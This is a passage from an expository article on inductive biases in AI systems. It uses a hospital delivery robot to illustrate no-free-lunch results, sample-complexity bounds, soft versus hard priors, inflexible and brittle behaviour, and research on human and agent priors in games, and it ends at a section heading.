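# Built-in assumptions in AI systems: how they speed up learning and why combinations of them can make behaviour inflexible

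## What it means to build an assumption into a learning system

Engineers building a hospital delivery robot can give it three assumptions before it has learned anything: that space has three dimensions, that unsupported objects fall, and that it should keep away from people. The robot will still have to learn from experience where the wards are, how a loaded tray shifts on a ramp and which doors stick, but the assumptions leave it less to learn. Without any notion of three-dimensional space, for example, it would need many camera images to learn that a trolley seen from the front and the same trolley seen from the side are one object.

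Researchers in machine learning, the study of programs that improve through data, call such assumptions inductive biases. The name comes from induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. True assumptions raise a system's sample efficiency, meaning that it needs fewer examples or trials to reach a given performance. False ones can permanently limit its performance. For example, a robot whose software cannot represent a rising object will mispredict the path of every helium balloon a patient lets go of. Likewise, a robot that must stay a metre from everybody works well in an empty corridor but waits indefinitely outside a busy lift. Such behaviour is inflexible because it stays the same, or changes very slowly, despite plenty of evidence that it no longer works.

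### Why data alone never settle the matter

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of bias in 1980. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, report it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict agreement with the examples from which the system learns. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), a review, still starts from Mitchell's wording and credits him with a proof that a learner without any bias can do no better than memorise.

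A small calculation makes the reason plain. The robot watches a ball roll down a corridor and records its distance after 0, 1 and 2 seconds: 0, 1 and 2 metres. Where will the ball be after 3 seconds? The straight line d = t gives 3 metres. But the curve

d = t + c · t(t − 1)(t − 2)

passes through the same three points whatever the value of c, because the added term is zero at each of the three recorded times. At 3 seconds it gives 3 + 6c. With c = 1 the ball is 9 metres away, and with c = −0.5 it is back where it started. Since c can be any number, the three measurements are compatible with every possible answer. A fourth measurement would fix c, but one could then add a term that vanishes at all four times, and so on without end. Anyone who answers "3 metres" has used something besides the measurements, perhaps a liking for straight lines, or the belief that a ball keeps its speed if nobody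 touches it.

Gordon and desJardins make the same point with toy blocks. A learner must learn which blocks stay put on a table, and has seen a small blue cube stay and a small red sphere roll off. If it favours size and colour, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable. If it considers only shape, it will conclude that cubes are. Both conclusions fit the two examples, but only the learner that considers shape correctly predicts that a small blue sphere will roll off. A learner needs a bias, and some biases suit the task better than others.

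"Bias" also has a more familiar meaning, which can mislead here. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, point out that "racial bias" and "gender bias" almost always refer to unequal treatment of people from different groups, while statisticians use "bias" to mean a regular pattern of error. An inductive bias is unequal treatment of hypotheses, such as ranking a straight line ahead of a wiggly one. This is not unfair to anyone in itself, but it can lead to unequal treatment of people. If the engineers build the robot's person detector on the assumption that people are upright and of adult height, the detector may well learn quickly, but the robot will run into children and wheelchair users while keeping its distance from the nurses.

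### The no-free-lunch theorem

No learning method is the best choice for every problem. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the first of what are now called the no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on cases outside its training data. On this average, even choosing the method that did best on held-back data works no better than choosing the one that did worst.

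Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give a version small enough to check by hand. Each morning someone predicts whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of previous mornings. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories. There are 128 possible prediction rules, because a rule must give one of two answers for each of the seven records that could exist before a prediction. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is therefore wrong half the time on average, and a rule that expects good oatmeal to continue does no better than one that expects it to stop.

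Wolpert summed this up as all algorithms being equivalent, on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that this goes too far, and they are right. Giving all histories equal weight amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future, even though it looks neutral. Even after two thousand tasty mornings, the chance that the next is tasty is still one half. Nobody can learn anything in such a world, so all methods of learning do equally badly there. A weaker claim holds without the equal weights. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm has an inductive bias, which fits some situations and not others.

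In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert denies that he ever advocated giving all possible problems equal weight, and describes equal weights as a tool for proofs. An algorithm's success depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. He also cautions that to choose an algorithm, one has to know in what way the real world is regular, not just that it isn't a random draw from all possible worlds.

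Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence that real data are regular. They measure regularity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given set of data. Random data almost never have short descriptions, since at most one string of bits in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, but real datasets compress well. Neural networks also lean towards simple patterns, even with random weights and no training. When the team turned tables of airline delays and online clicks into images and fed them to networks designed for photographs, the networks fitted the true labels more readily than random ones. Wolpert objects that earlier work of this kind merely assumes a world that favours short programs and then derives the consequences. His objection has less force against measurements of actual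 datasets, although the step from past datasets to future ones is itself an induction.

None of this counts against giving the hospital robot its three assumptions, because a hospital is not a random draw from all conceivable worlds. Nearly everything in it falls when dropped, for example. The theorem does not settle how much to build in, and researchers still disagree about it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest viewing many standard methods as taking two inputs, the data and a model that specifies which answers are allowed. One can then ask separately whether the method uses the data well given the model and whether the model suits the hospital.

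### Where an assumption can sit

An engineer can build an assumption into the robot in several places. The input format is the easiest to overlook. If the sensors pass on an object's size and colour but not its shape, the robot cannot learn that spheres roll off tables, however many it watches. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) saw this as a fundamental difficulty for the learning programs of their day, because a program with a fixed and unsuitable language may be unable to describe a new concept, and therefore unable to learn it. To build in the assumption about space, the engineer might supply each point in the room as three coordinates instead of a dot in a flat picture.

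Another place is the architecture. A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights, and the architecture is the plan by which these combine. The usual example is the convolutional network for images. As Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes it, one starts from a network in which everything connects to everything, removes most of the connections, and forces the rest to share weights across the image. A cup in the left corner then activates the same weights as a cup in the right corner, so the network does not have to learn cups twice. (The technical name for the underlying property is equivariance: moving the input moves the output in the same way.)

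Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. To teach the robot that things fall, engineers might add a term that raises the loss whenever the robot forecasts that an unsupported cup will hang in the air. The robot can still make that forecast if the data are strong enough to outweigh the extra loss.

The weights also need starting values. These are usually random, but they can strongly affect how many examples a network needs to learn a task. In meta-learning, researchers first train a network on many related tasks to find starting weights from which it can learn a new task quickly. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a network with such weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture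 with random starting weights needed about 20,000.

They then trained 430 models of four common types to test how far starting weights can make up for architecture. In one task, a network had to learn a concept such as "red and large" from five examples. Networks with random starting weights reached between 64 and 73 per cent accuracy after 200 training steps, depending on the architecture and the input format. With meta-learned weights, all of them reached between 82 and 86 per cent after a single step. So quite different architectures can contain the same assumption. But every architecture failed badly on problems far from those in the earlier training, an early sign that a built-in assumption can cause trouble outside the conditions it came from.

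*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) gives a longer list that includes the choice of optimisation method and adding altered copies of the training examples. The list is mainly about systems that predict. A robot also acts, so there are two more places to build in assumptions.

Engineers can also build an assumption into the reward or into a safety filter. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, or less of a penalty. Engineers could, for example, subtract ten points for every second that a robot spends within a metre of a person. A safety filter is a component that changes the system's chosen action as little as is needed to keep it within stated limits. If the robot's controller orders full speed towards a nurse, the filter cuts the speed. The filter doesn't change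 the weights, but it affects learning because it determines which actions the robot carries out, and so which experiences it collects. If the filter always keeps the robot at least a metre from people, the robot gathers no data on how they behave at half a metre.

A finished robot will have assumptions in several of these places at once, often built in by different engineers. Gordon and desJardins noted in 1995 that biases may reinforce one another or conflict, and that few researchers had studied these interactions.

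### Hard and soft, facts and rules, written and inherited

The harm a false assumption causes depends first on whether it is hard or soft. No amount of data can overturn a hard assumption, because the system cannot represent the alternatives or has given them a probability of zero. A soft assumption favours some solutions, but enough contrary data overrides it.

If the engineers allow only straight lines and the rolling ball slows down, the robot will go on fitting straight lines to a curve. Wilson recommends the softer approach of allowing complicated curves but adding a penalty to the loss that grows with the power of t. The penalty is the sum of γ^j · w_j², where w_j is the number that multiplies t^j and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 10, the penalty is 10 for the straight line through the three points and 1,990 for the curve with c = 1, so the robot will stay very close to the line while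 the line fits. If later measurements depart from the line, each adds to the line's loss while the penalty for the better curve stays the same. At some point the curve will have the lower total loss, and the robot will switch to it.

*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate about language models and linguistics, defends the view that in large neural networks the hard limits matter less than the soft constraints within those limits. Two critics, Rawski and Heinz, doubt that the contrast between hard and soft constraints makes sense. For a robot, at least, a workable test is whether any possible run of data would change its behaviour. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a soft assumption that takes a million examples to shift is effectively hard for a robot that will see only a thousand.

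Whether an assumption is hard is also separate from whether it is true. An assumption is misspecified if it is false in the environment where the system works. A hard assumption does no damage if it is true there, and a false assumption may only slow learning if it is soft.

Only two of the robot's three assumptions, however, can be true or false. "Space has three dimensions" and "things fall" describe the world, and observation can confirm or refute them. "Keep away from people" is a rule about what to do. No observation can contradict it, because it is not a prediction. Someone has to judge it by its purpose, which is presumably to prevent injuries. The rule does depend on descriptive assumptions that can be false, for instance that a metre is far enough or that the detector finds everyone. A robot still needs rules or goals of some kind. As Waters and Honenberger observe, preferences are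 themselves asymmetries, and a system with no asymmetries would be of little use as a guide to action.

Designers write some assumptions into a system explicitly, and earlier training leaves others in the weights. Suppose the hospital robot spent its first year in a warehouse where everyone wore a yellow vest. It may have learned to recognise people by the colour yellow, and so keep a safe distance from paramedics on the ward but not from nurses in blue. Goyal and Bengio remark that a system's preferences are sometimes implicit and not what its designer intended. An engineer who wrote "things fall" into the loss can delete that term, but the assumption about yellow vests has no such term, and nobody would know to look for it until the robot encountered someone wearing another colour.

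## What a strong assumption gains, and what it costs when it is wrong

In the warehouse, the assumption about yellow vests let the robot recognise people after very few examples. It did harm only on the ward. Assumptions that engineers build in deliberately can also help in one setting and do harm in another. In simple cases, one can measure both the benefit and the harm by the number of examples or trials.

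### Counting the examples an assumption saves

Suppose the robot has to learn which of ten pieces of equipment roll away when it bumps into them. It can approach each piece from the front or from the side, which makes twenty situations. A rule, or hypothesis, gives a yes or a no for every situation, so there are 2^20 possible rules, or 1,048,576. If the engineers build in the assumption that a piece behaves the same from whichever side the robot approaches, a rule needs only one answer per piece, which leaves 2^10 rules, or 1,024.

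How many examples does the robot need before it can trust a rule that has fitted all of them? The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proved the standard result in 1984, and *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the short proof. Let H be the set of rules that the robot considers and |H| their number. Call a rule bad if it is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples right with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are no more than |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives all m examples is at most |H| · e^(−εm). To keep this below some small δ, the robot needs

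m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples, where ln is the natural logarithm. With that many, the chance is at least 1 − δ that every rule still standing is right in at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases.

If ε and δ are both 0.05, the robot needs about 337 examples to choose among 2^20 rules and about 199 to choose among 2^10. An assumption that narrows the larger set to the smaller one therefore excludes 99.9 per cent of the rules but saves only 41 per cent of the examples. Each halving of the set saves about 14 examples, whatever the set's size, so an assumption has to exclude a large share of the rules to save many examples.

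These figures are worst-case guarantees, and the robot may well need fewer examples. If all twenty situations are equally common, 79 examples are enough without the assumption and 51 with it, by direct calculation. Noise increases the number needed. Wheels sometimes stick, so perhaps no rule is right every time. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives a bound for this case. To be 95 per cent sure that no rule's error on the examples understates its true error by more than five percentage points, the robot needs ln(|H|/δ)/(2ε²) examples. This is about 3,372 for the large set and 1,986 for the small one, so the assumption now reduces the number by nearly 1,400.

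*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures how much information a task requires from built-in assumptions. This is the negative logarithm of the fraction of rules fitting the training data that also work on new cases. Suppose the robot has bumped into all ten objects from the front and none from the side. Each of the ten untested situations could go either way, so 1,024 rules fit the data, and only one of them is right in every situation. The robot therefore lacks ten bits of information, and the assumption that which side the robot hits makes no difference supplies all ten.

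The team estimates that the information needed grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the inputs can vary, but much more slowly with the fineness of detail. By this measure, an assumption that removes a whole way of varying, such as the viewing angle, is far more useful than one that blurs small details. The estimates rely on strong simplifications, such as each class of data lying on its own sphere, and the team offers them as a guide to trends rather than as precise values.

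### When the right answer is not on the list

The bound for a noise-free world holds only if the true rule is in H. But many trolleys have wheels fixed in one direction, so they roll when the robot bumps them from the front but not when it bumps them from the side. A robot that must give one answer for both sides will be wrong about such a trolley in one of the twenty situations, however many examples it sees. If all ten objects are trolleys of this kind, the robot will be wrong half the time.

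The engineers could have made the assumption soft by giving half the prior probability to the 1,024 rules that ignore the side and dividing the other half equally among the remaining 1,047,552. The proof still works if ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|, where P(h) is the prior probability of rule h. If the side makes no difference, the robot now needs about 212 examples instead of 199. If the side does matter, it needs about 351 instead of the 337 it would have needed with no assumption. The soft assumption therefore adds about 14 examples in either case, but it lets the robot learn about the trolleys.

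They could be much more confident than that. If they give the unfavoured rules a combined probability of one in a million, the robot can still find one of these rules, but slowly, after about 613 examples. If the combined probability is exactly zero, it never finds one.

Wilson uses bounds of this type to support his case for soft assumptions. He cites experiments in which networks with a soft preference for rotational symmetry often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and much better where the data had only an approximate symmetry or none. He even calls hard restrictions unnecessary. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) takes the opposite view, that every learning method, including deep neural networks, must have restrictive assumptions. The trolley example is compatible with both views. The softer robot considers all 2^20 rules, but none in which a trolley rolls only on Mondays.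 And since prior probabilities must add up to one, a preference for some rules always makes others harder to learn. According to the 2025 textbook, prior information that does not match the data may loosen the guarantee instead of tightening it.

All these bounds also require that the robot's future cases come from the same source as its examples, so they no longer apply if the robot changes buildings. The 2011 essay calls this requirement the most serious drawback of Valiant's theorem, because it rules out any prediction about circumstances different in kind from those already observed.

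### A falling-object learner in a weightless room

Suppose somebody moves the robot from the hospital to a space station, where a cup floats when the gripper lets go of it. How long will the robot keep predicting that cups will fall?

The answer depends on how the engineers expressed the assumption. A soft belief about a rate is often written as a Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which treats the robot as if it had already seen *a* objects fall and *b* objects float. The robot therefore gives the next object a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*) of falling. Each new drop adds one to *a* if the object falls or to *b* if it floats.

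With Beta(99, 1), the robot initially forecasts that 99 per cent of objects will fall. After k floating cups, its forecast is 99/(100 + k), which reaches one half after 98 cups and drops below it after the 99th. A robot with Beta(990, 10) starts with the same forecast, and in the hospital it would have been nearly indistinguishable from the first. But its forecast after k floating cups is 990/(1000 + k), which takes 981 cups to drop below one half.

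For comparison, a robot that starts at Beta(1, 1) gives either outcome an even chance. In the hospital it must watch 98 objects fall before its forecast reaches 99 per cent, at which point its belief is Beta(99, 1), the same as the built-in one. On the space station it expects fewer than half to fall after seeing a single cup float. The built-in belief therefore saves 98 observations in the hospital but requires 98 more on the space station. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the robot will be in orbit.

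If the engineers give a prior of exactly 1 to the hypothesis that 99 per cent of dropped objects fall, every other rate has a prior of zero. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed event under that hypothesis, then rescales the results. A hypothesis that starts at zero therefore stays at zero. Even after a million dropped cups float, the robot will still forecast a 99 per cent chance that the next one falls.

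### The form of a belief matters as well as its strength

The robot with Beta(99, 1) learns slowly because it assumes that one rate applies everywhere. It treats its 99 imaginary falls as evidence about the room it is in now, and it averages observations from the space station with those from the hospital.

Suppose instead that the engineers allow for two kinds of place. In the ordinary kind, 99 per cent of objects fall. In the other, 99 per cent float. The robot gives the second kind a prior probability of only 0.001, so at the start it expects a cup to fall with a probability of 98.9 per cent, practically the same forecast as before. But a floating cup is 99 times as likely in the second kind of place as in the first, so each one multiplies the odds by 99:

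- before any drop, the odds on the second kind are 1 to 999
- after one floating cup they are 99 to 999, and the forecast that the next cup will fall is 90 per cent
- after two they are 9,801 to 999, and the forecast is 10 per cent.

This robot switches after two contrary drops, although it began almost as sure as the robot that needed 981.

This assumption fails in a storeroom where half the objects are helium balloons, because neither of the robot's two possibilities describes such a place. As objects fall and float in random order, its forecast will swing between about 99 per cent and about 1 per cent and never settle near the correct 50. The robot's assumption about which kind of place it is in is soft, but it relies on a hard assumption that only two kinds exist. The engineers can repair this by reserving the 0.001 for "some other rate, and any rate is equally likely". After two cups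 float, the robot still lowers its forecast to 42 per cent, and in the storeroom its forecast is 50 per cent after four of the first eight objects fall.

### Inflexible and brittle behaviour

These calculations allow a precise definition of inflexible behaviour. When a system enters an environment where its behaviour no longer works, it fails some number of times, N, before the behaviour changes. The behaviour is inflexible if N is infinite, or much larger than it would be for a learner that had given the new environment even a small prior probability. On the space station, such a learner would need two failures. A robot that places cups by letting go of them above a tray, and stops when it expects fewer than half to fall, has an N of 99 with the weaker Beta belief and 981 with the stronger one. Soft assumptions can therefore make behaviour inflexible too.

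N depends on the robot's rule for acting as well as on its beliefs. If the robot lets go only when it is at least 90 per cent sure that the cup will fall, N is 11 for the weaker belief and 101 for the stronger one. Requiring more certainty before letting go makes the robot change its behaviour sooner.

A system's behaviour is brittle if it succeeds often under expected conditions but its success rate drops steeply after a small departure from them, before it has had any chance to learn. For example, a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre. Suppose a robot closes its gripper at that moment and can tolerate an error of 0.02 seconds either way. It catches china cups nearly every time but misses every paper cup that air resistance delays by 0.03 seconds.

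Brittleness and inflexibility can occur separately. If the catching robot misses the first paper cup but measures how late it was and adjusts its timing to catch the second, its behaviour is brittle but not inflexible. The robot that lets go of cups above a tray is inflexible but not brittle. Its success rate falls only from 99 to 95 per cent when one object in twenty floats instead of one in a hundred, but on the space station it repeats the same mistake 99 times. A wider gripper would help the catching robot but not the other one.

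### What players lose when a game hides the cues

Experimenters can remove the cues to which people apply their assumptions, even though they cannot set a person's prior to Beta(99, 1). In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a small browser game in which a figure has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and an angry pink creature, fetch a key and reach a door. They then changed the game's appearance without changing its layout, reward or shortest route to the door. For each version they recruited 120 new players online, told them nothing about the goal, and gave them up to 30 minutes.

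| Version of the game | Mean time (minutes) | Mean deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Meanings hidden (objects are plain blocks) | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Meanings reversed (dangers look like treats) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Meanings and objects hidden (decoy blocks everywhere) | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Affordances hidden (empty space looks like platforms) | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
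| Affordances and similarity hidden (no two platforms look alike) | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Gravity turned sideways | about 3 | higher than original | higher than original |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | higher than original | higher than original |
| All object cues hidden | 20 | 40 | about 9 times the original |

An affordance is an action that an object allows, such as standing on a platform or climbing a ladder. The team masked affordances by filling the empty space with textures like those of the platforms. Players could still learn that one texture was solid and then look for it elsewhere. The last step in that series prevented this by giving every platform and ladder its own texture.

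In the rows on meaning, recognisable objects saved players 2.5 minutes compared with plain blocks. A false assumption was worse than none. Players took 1.8 minutes longer than with plain blocks when the spikes and the creature looked like ice cream and coins, and the key and the door looked like dangers. The players' routes show why the true assumption helped. In the original game nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 reached the key first.

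General assumptions mattered more than specific ones. Players did worse without the assumption that anything that stands out is worth a visit, or that things that look alike behave alike, than without knowing what a key is for. Dubey and colleagues note that infants seem to acquire these abilities in roughly the order of their importance in the game, starting with a basic notion of objects at about two months. This match is suggestive, but the rankings have only a few entries.

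With every object cue hidden, players wandered almost at random, and many reported that they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the team raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute mean probably understates the difficulty because it covers only people who stayed to the end.

Turning gravity sideways added only about a minute to players' times. This does not show that people hardly rely on gravity, because the team rotated the entire game window. Everything still fell towards the same edge of the picture, and a player could undo much of the change by tilting their head. Catching a ball in orbit, as astronauts have done, is a much harder test. The result does fit the calculation with two kinds of place, because a player who can imagine one clear alternative, and sees it confirmed with every jump, needs few contrary examples.

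The altered games may simply have been harder to look at, so Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning agent on similar changes to a smaller game. They gave the agent an extra reward for exploring unfamiliar situations because two standard methods had failed to solve even the small game in 10 million steps. Hiding meanings, objects or affordances made no significant difference to the agent, but hiding similarity nearly doubled the steps it needed. The team attributes this to the agent's convolutional network, which has the assumption about similar appearances built into its architecture. If so, the agent lost the one assumption it shared with the players. The evidence is thin because the result for each version is an average over five runs and includes only runs that succeeded.

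Comparing people with the agent also shows what people gain from their assumptions. In the same small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses to finish, and about 6,500 after the team replaced the pictures with uninformative textures. The agent needed about 4 million for either version.

In a final game, the same knowledge hurt the players' performance. The screen showed a robot and a princess, and the team had placed hidden rewards in the empty space between and around them. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players' guess was reasonable, since nobody had mentioned hidden rewards. Their behaviour was also not inflexible in the sense defined above, because they never saw any evidence against the guess. The robot on the space station can learn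 from each floating cup, but the players' assumption led them away from the places where they would have found out that it was wrong.

### Hand-tuned assumptions in game-playing agents

Designers of learning agents had meanwhile built in many assumptions of their own. In the 2010s, researchers testing reinforcement learning on old Atari video games gradually settled on a set of tricks that made the agents learn faster. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) examines four of these tricks.

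The usual agents clipped all rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so that the same settings would suit games with very different scores. This changes the agent's goal. If a coin is worth 1 point and a treasure chest is worth 100, both now count as 1, and the agent will prefer two coins to one chest. The agents also discounted future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is fixed. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a per cent of its value. They repeated every chosen action four times and received the screen as a small grey image, several frames at once.

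The team built an agent that adjusted all of these for itself. It rescaled its rewards, learned its own discount factor, chose how long to repeat each action and processed the raw colour screen. They then restored the fixed versions one at a time and compared the results over 57 games. The learned discount did slightly better than the tuned one, the learned repetition almost as well as the fixed one, and the raw screen better than the grey image. Only reward clipping clearly did better than its adaptive replacement, although on some games, such as Centipede, the clipped agent got stuck in a poor strategy. Agents that dropped an assumption without replacing it, by using raw rewards or giving the distant future full weight, performed very poorly overall.

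The team then ran both agents, without retuning, on 28 simulated control tasks that the Atari tricks were not designed for. The adaptive agent did much better on average and was rarely worse on any single task. It also did better overall than an earlier agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks. The experiment does not show which trick caused the difference, because the team replaced all of them at once. Clipping cannot have distorted the rewards, since they already lie between 0 and 1 in these tasks. Hessel and colleagues also point out that the tricks depend on one another: an engineer who changes the number of repetitions has to change the discount factor as well, and then perhaps the size of the learning steps.

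These agents are now outdated, but it is still true that a designer who tests a system only in the setting it was tuned for will see an assumption's benefits and miss its drawbacks. AlphaZero was a precedent for the work of Hessel and colleagues. It learned the board game Go without the human games and Go-specific features its predecessor had relied on. It played Go better than that predecessor, and the same method could also learn chess and shogi.

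### When a preference for simple functions hurts

Some assumptions are built into standard components, and engineers may not recognise them as assumptions. One is the tendency of neural networks to favour simple patterns. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where this tendency is harmful.

Teney and colleagues worked with the activation function, a small formula that a network applies to the numbers passing through it. The usual choice, called ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Earlier work had traced much of networks' tendency toward simplicity to this choice. Teney and colleagues instead used data to find the function's shape. They defined it as a line through about 50 adjustable points, trained a network with it, measured the error on held-back data, moved the points to reduce that error,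 and started again with fresh random weights. To measure the trained network's complexity, they tracked its output along a straight line from one data point to another and added up all the rises and falls.

The search brought almost no improvement in sorting images into categories. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at something very close to GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU that was already popular. Researchers had tuned their networks on such images for years, so the assumption fits these images well. But the new activation functions were clearly better when the networks had to give the same answers as numbers on a scale (the value 7 instead of the category "seven"), and the more accurate networks were also the more complex ones.

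Results on tables of data were similar. On 16 datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, a much older method that splits the data by yes-or-no questions. Networks with learned activation functions did about as well as the trees. The hospital robot would meet this problem if it had to predict whether a ward door is open, because the answer changes abruptly from yes to no when visiting hours end. A network biased towards gradual changes will blur that boundary until it has been trained on many examples from both sides. The best degree of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLU did quite well on some.

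The differences were largest in arithmetic with remainders, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 27. In these tasks, the correct answer repeatedly rises steadily and then drops to zero. Networks with learned activation functions reached the solution about ten times faster than those with ReLU. One activation function, learned on 22 such tasks together, gave an average accuracy of 61.5 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for ReLU.

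*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) supports the same picture by showing that networks with a stronger preference for simplicity did significantly better on simple targets, and that their advantage shrank as the targets became more complex. Neither result shows how much the preference hurts performance in large modern systems. Teney and colleagues used small, plain networks to isolate the effect, and they say that other parts of a bigger architecture may already weaken it.

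One of their experiments resembles the robot's trouble with yellow vests. They made collages of a handwritten digit and a small photograph. In the training images, both halves indicated the right answer. The ReLU network relied on the digit, which was easier, and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A network with a different activation function relied more on the photograph, but it never matched a network trained on informative photographs alone, and with long enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digits.

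## Assumptions about space: dimensions, positions and directions

Neural networks prefer simple functions as a side effect of standard components, but engineers deliberately build assumptions about space into a robot. The assumption that space has three dimensions usually comes with two others that people rarely state. One is that nearby points behave alike, so if the floor is slippery here, it is probably slippery ten centimetres away. The other is that no position or direction is special, so a cup is still a cup wherever it is in the ward and whichever way its handle points. Each of the three assumptions can be false while the others are true. Neighbouring squares on a chessboard always differ in colour, for example, and in a river the downstream direction is special even though water at nearby points moves in much the same way.

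### How many dimensions

Suppose the hospital robot divides a region 10 metres across into cells of 10 centimetres and has to learn which cells are blocked. A flat map has 100 × 100 = 10^4 cells, and a three-dimensional map 10 metres high has 100 × 100 × 100 = 10^6. Each cell is either free or blocked, so there are 2^10,000 possible flat maps and 2^1,000,000 possible three-dimensional ones. With ε and δ at 0.05, the bound for noise-free examples is about 139,000 random examples for the flat map and 13.9 million for the three-dimensional one. These are worst-case figures, but the hundredfold difference between them is why engineers like flat maps.

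The flat map stores one value per cell, free or blocked, so it can't show that the space under a table is free at some heights and blocked at others. A laser scanner at ankle height detects only the four thin legs, so the robot marks the cells between them as free, drives through and hits the table top. Further scans at ankle height won't help. Marking a cell as blocked after a collision would work for this robot, but a low cleaning robot using the same map could then no longer drive under the table. The engineers could instead store the height of the clearance in each cell. This takes only 10^4 numbers and works for tables, but not for a bookcase where the robot has to put a cup between two shelves.

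Three dimensions can also be too few. Suppose the robot has an arm with seven joints. Describing the arm's posture takes seven angles, so the possible postures form a seven-dimensional space, even though the arm moves in three-dimensional space. With 100 settings per joint there are 10^14 postures, and a robot that tried one every second would need about three million years to try them all. The gripper's position and orientation take only six numbers, three for each, so there is generally one way for the arm to move while the gripper stays still, much as a person can rest a palm on a table and swing the elbow. If the engineers record only the gripper's position and orientation, the robot cannot distinguish a posture in which the elbow clears the bed rail from one in which it hits a patient.

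Neither example counts against building in the assumption that space has three dimensions. The robot can use ordinary geometry to calculate where each part of the arm will be from the seven angles, instead of learning this for each posture. But a task sometimes requires a different number of dimensions than the room has.

### Inferring the dimension from movement

*Is There Something Out There?* (Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal, 2003) described a procedure by which a simulated organism could do without this assumption and discover the number of dimensions by moving around, even if it didn't know how its inputs and outputs were connected to its body. The procedure relies on an idea that goes back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, that spatial changes are the ones an observer can compensate for by moving. If an apple moves to the right, the image on a person's retina changes, but the person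 can restore it by moving to the right as well. They can't undo a change in the apple's colour this way.

In a follow-up, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors and effectors*, applied the idea to the head of a virtual rat with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers. The surroundings were nine small lights. The program received 300 scrambled input signals and sent out 300 scrambled commands, with no information about what any of them did. It then made three counts:

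- With the lights still and the head moving, the inputs could change in 14 independent ways.
- With the head still and the lights moving, they could change in 27 ways, three for each light.
- Together, the two sets contained 35 independent ways, although 14 + 27 is 41.

The missing six are changes that either the rat's own movement or a movement of the lights could produce. They correspond to the rigid motions of three-dimensional space, which are shifts in three directions and turns around three axes. A space of n dimensions has n(n + 1)/2 such motions, which gives three for a plane, six for ordinary space and ten for four-dimensional space, so a count of six implies three dimensions.

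The program made fewer assumptions than an ordinary robot, but it still assumed that inputs vary smoothly with commands and that the sensors pick up enough to reveal every change in the surroundings. It also needed one period in which the surroundings stayed still and another in which only the surroundings moved, which a busy ward would not provide. It could not yet distinguish shifts from turns.

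Alban Laflaquière and colleagues later used a neural network for a similar purpose. According to Science Trends' *Exploring Spatial Representation In Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the network had to predict what a simple robot would sense after a given movement. When the team trained it on data from actual exploration, its internal code for the robot's postures came to match the layout of positions in space, including the distances between them. When they presented the data in an inconsistent order, the code was arbitrary. The article describes the results as very preliminary.

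It also points out that a robot can discover only the directions in which it can move. If the hospital robot had wheels and a fixed camera but no arm, it could compensate for two kinds of shift and one kind of turn. From this total of three, it would conclude that space has two dimensions. It would interpret a cup rising from a table as a cup changing its appearance. This would repeat the mistake of the flat map, so an engineer who knows that the room has three dimensions has good reason to build that assumption into the robot.

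### Nearness and position in a convolutional network

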